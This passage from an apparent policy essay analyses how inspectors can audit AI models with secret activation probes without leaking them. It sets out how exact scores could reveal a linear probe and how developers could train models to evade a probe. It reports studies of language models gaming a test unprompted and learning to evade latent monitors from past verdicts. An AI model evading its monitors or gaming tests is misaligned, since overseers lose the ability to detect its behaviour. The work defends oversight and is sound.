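Averaging the scores over a response doesn't prevent this, because the average score is the score of the average activation, which the developer can calculate. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,193 unknowns, so inspectors who released an exact score for each of 10,000 responses could give away the whole probe in one audit. A developer that didn't know which layer the probe used could solve the equations for each of the 80 layers and check the solutions against the remaining 1,807 scores. A rough copy might need far fewer scores, since Ying and colleagues estimated that the activations they studied had fewer than 100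 effective dimensions. A developer couldn't solve for a non-linear probe this simply, but could still train an imitation on the scores.

For an audit of 10,000 responses, the most that each kind of report could reveal is as follows:

| What inspectors report | Maximum information, in bits |
|---|---|
| One verdict for the audit | 1 |
| A verdict from each of ten probes | 10 |
| The share of responses flagged | About 13 |
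| Which responses the probe flagged | 10,000 |
| A 16-bit score for each response | 160,000 |

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives a worked example from a different field. Language models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics processors, and the search kept a new version only if it scored better than the last. Over ten rounds, reporting only whether each version was better would reveal 10 bits, while reporting exact scores on three test configurations could reveal 1,920. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the final score was inflated by no more than a tenth of the scale, the test would need about 530 configurations if it reported only whether each version was better, and about 67,000 if it reported exact scores.

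Sixteen of the 53 apparent improvements failed to carry over to a configuration that Gallego scored only once, at the end, even though nobody had told the models to game the test. Two of the 16 failures were not due to gaming, because the hardware left no room for improvement in that configuration. Gallego ran each combination of task and model once, on one type of chip, so the failure rate is uncertain.

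Reporting separate results for each probe or type of violation is also risky. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) simulated attacks on four collections of language-model tests. The attacker submitted random combinations of existing models and used the feedback to build a final entry. When the feedback showed only new records in the overall score, the final entry led on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials on average. The rate was 95% when the feedback showed scores on each task for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. The attacker made 2,048 submissions for one collection and 32,768 for the others, far more than any inspectorate would allow.

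Ordinary reuse seems to do much less harm. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of over 100 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, that found little evidence of severe overfitting. But those entrants mostly wanted better models, and a developer trying to get a forbidden model through inspection might use the feedback more like the simulated attacker did. Inspectors would be wise to keep the scores secret and report only one verdict for the whole audit, using a rule they set beforehand.

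### How to reuse a secret test

A holdout is data that statisticians set aside for a final check. A model's score on the holdout is a fair estimate of its performance on new data only if nobody used the holdout to choose the model. Once an analyst changes a model because of its holdout score, the model and the holdout are no longer independent, even if the analyst never sees the data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) illustrate this with random data in *The reusable holdout*. They generated a training set and a holdout set, each with 10,000 examples that had 10,000 attributes, and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of them appeared to be over 63% accurate on the holdout set.

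Their remedy, called Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the training data freely but consult the holdout only through a program. For each figure the analyst asks about, such as a classifier's accuracy, the program compares the training and holdout values. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised tolerance, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout value with random noise added and subtracts one from a limited budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

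The noise hides the influence of any single example, a property known as differential privacy. The analyst can therefore learn about the data in general but very little about the particular examples in the holdout. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than roughly the square of that size. In the experiment on random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result, though with weaker settings than the proof requires.

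A simpler version returns only yes or no and limits both the number of questions and the number of failures. If inspectors use a probe for at most 20 audits and retire it after its second failure, there are only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 possible histories, so the developer could distinguish at most 211 probe designs. If they used it 20 times regardless of the results, there would be about a million possible histories.

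Inspectors could use Thresholdout for their test prompts by publishing some, keeping others from the same pool secret, and telling the developer only whether roughly the same share of responses were flagged on both sets. The proof for Thresholdout covers hostile analysts as well as honest ones, so in that respect the method suits an audit.

However, the guarantee covers only luck in the choice of test data. A developer could cheat without such luck by training a model until the secret probe flags almost none of its forbidden responses. The probe would flag the same low share on new prompts from the same pool, and Thresholdout would correctly confirm that result, even though the model still broke the norm.

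Other assumptions of the theory also fail. It requires the holdout to be a random sample from a fixed population. Inspectors could draw prompts that way, but people write concept datasets deliberately, and no agreed population of probes exists. The theory also assumes that the developer has no other source of information about the holdout, but leaks and published research would provide some. Finally, noise can make a compliant model close to the limit fail by chance, and few governments would accept sanctions that depended on a random number.

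### When the developer learns what inspectors look for

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a problem closer to a probe audit, in which a developer learns what kinds of task an evaluator uses and specialises in them. In their model, society cares about many tasks, some more than others. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks, and the developer may know others. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and score the results. The developer then trains a model to maximise its expected score, and after that the evaluator chooses the tasks.

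If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator doesn't know every task that matters. But if the evaluator secretly draws a single task at random, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. The loss to society is then at most

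4B·d

where B is the largest difference in score that any task can show between two models, and d measures how far the developer's expectations are from the tasks' real importance. For two equally important tasks that the developer expects with probabilities of 60% and 40%, d is 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss could be at most 0.4, which is a loose limit.

A single task gives a very noisy score, so an evaluator would want to use more. With k tasks per round whose scores have variance σ², the variance of the average is about σ²/k. But the developer sees the tasks afterwards and learns the evaluator's habits. After t rounds, the loss is at most

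4B·kt/(kt + N)

where N is the number of possible tasks. This assumes that the developer knows all N tasks and starts with the right idea of their importance. With 400 possible tasks, ten rounds of four tasks make the fraction 0.09. Ten rounds of 32 tasks make it 0.44, though the variance of each score is only an eighth as large.

To stop the loss from growing, the evaluator has to find and add kinds of task it had neglected. New questions of the same kinds aren't enough, because the developer has already learned which kinds to expect. Similarly, inspectors who wrote new examples of the same kind of lie for every audit would still show developers what kind of lie they look for.

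Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They used the results of 48 AI models on 13,542 questions to estimate eight underlying skills and build a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that used four of the skills. Without correction, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. When the evaluator moved 10% or 20% of its weight towards neglected areas in each round, the loss peaked and then fell. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly. The simulated developer behaved as the theory assumes, so the experiment doesn't show how a real company would respond.

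In this model, training for a task always produces real improvement, but a developer that trains an AI against a probe can improve the AI's score without improving its behaviour. The results therefore support keeping secret which forms of forbidden behaviour inspectors will test, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a secret probe would catch an AI trained to evade it.

### What to tell a developer that fails

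An honest developer whose model fails needs to know which behaviour to change, and ideally to see examples. It rarely needs the score or the name of the probe that flagged the model, which are more useful for passing the next audit than for fixing the behaviour.

The strictest policy is to give only one verdict per model. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes this kind of sealed exam for AI benchmarks, in which developers freeze their submissions before seeing the tasks. But developers can produce many variants of a model, so inspectors would have to count verdicts per developer. Since a government could make its companies share what they learn, a treaty might have to count them per state. A single false alarm could also rule out an honest developer's very expensive model, with no chance to correct the error.

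Delaying results helps mainly if the developer has to submit several versions before seeing any of the results. Kaggle similarly withholds scores on its private test data until a contest ends. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, if a developer submits ten versions together, the chance that at least one passes by luck is at most ten in a million. Choosing a final version after ten successive verdicts could raise that to 1,024 in a million. If each verdict arrives three months late and the developer then tries again, it learns just as much, only more slowly. An honest developer would also have to wait, perhaps while a model with a real fault was already in use.

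Limits on resubmission are easier to accept, because a developer with three attempts a year could distinguish at most eight probe designs but could still show that a repair had worked. Penalties already discourage repeated attempts, since a cheating developer learns mostly from failures and each failure may bring sanctions. Limits therefore matter most in voluntary tests, where failing has few consequences. Inspectors could also check a resubmitted model with both the old probe and a new one. If it passed the old probe and failed the new one, they would have reason to suspect that the developer had adjusted the model to pass the old probe instead of fixing the behaviour.

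Inspectors who retired a probe after one or two failures could disclose it after the verdict, which would help both the developer and an accused state. But inspectors would constantly need new probes. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 new ones in five years, although researchers were producing hundreds a year. A replacement that closely resembled the retired probe would restore little secrecy. In Gallego's experiments, hiding a test configuration didn't protect it if it came from a standard list that a model could guess.

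Aggregate findings suit an honest developer best. Inspectors could report that a model hides its own mistakes from users during financial tasks, without saying which probes flagged it or how strongly. The developer could then look for the behaviour with its own tests. Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset only for corrections. Inspectors could likewise keep one group of probes for detailed advice and another for verdicts, and expect developers to learn the first group. This seems the best compromise if the two groups differ enough that preparing for one doesn't help much with the other.

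Inspectors should also keep verdicts away from the model under test. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani found in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (September 2026) that language models can use a monitor's past verdicts to lower its later detection rate.

### Measuring a safe number of reuses

The counting argument puts an upper limit on how much a developer can learn, but it doesn't show how quickly a probe's detection rate would fall. To measure this, a referee could ask several teams to build models that break a norm, and give the teams different numbers of verdicts from the same secret probe, say none, five or 20. One group of teams would receive random verdicts instead, so that the referee could separate the effect of real information from the effect of extra practice.

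Inspectors would then score each team's final model with the secret probe and with an unused probe built by the same procedure. If only the secret probe's detection rate fell, the teams had learned something specific to it from the verdicts, and replacing it would solve the problem. If both rates fell equally, replacing it with another probe of the same kind would not help. The organisers should repeat the experiment with different kinds of report, because the number that is safe to release could be lower for exact scores than for verdicts. They would need nearly 100 independent models in each group to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection from 60% to 40%.

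The safe number of reuses also depends on how likely detection has to be. In the first deterrence example, the detection probability had to exceed 0.2. If it started at 0.6 and fell by 0.05 with each verdict, it would reach 0.2 after eight verdicts, and inspectors would want to retire the probe well before then.

An inspectorate could keep measuring how much its verdicts reveal about its probes by running an extra probe in every audit and never reporting that probe's results or using them in a verdict. If the other probes made fewer detections over the years but the unreported one did not, developers would probably be learning from the verdicts.
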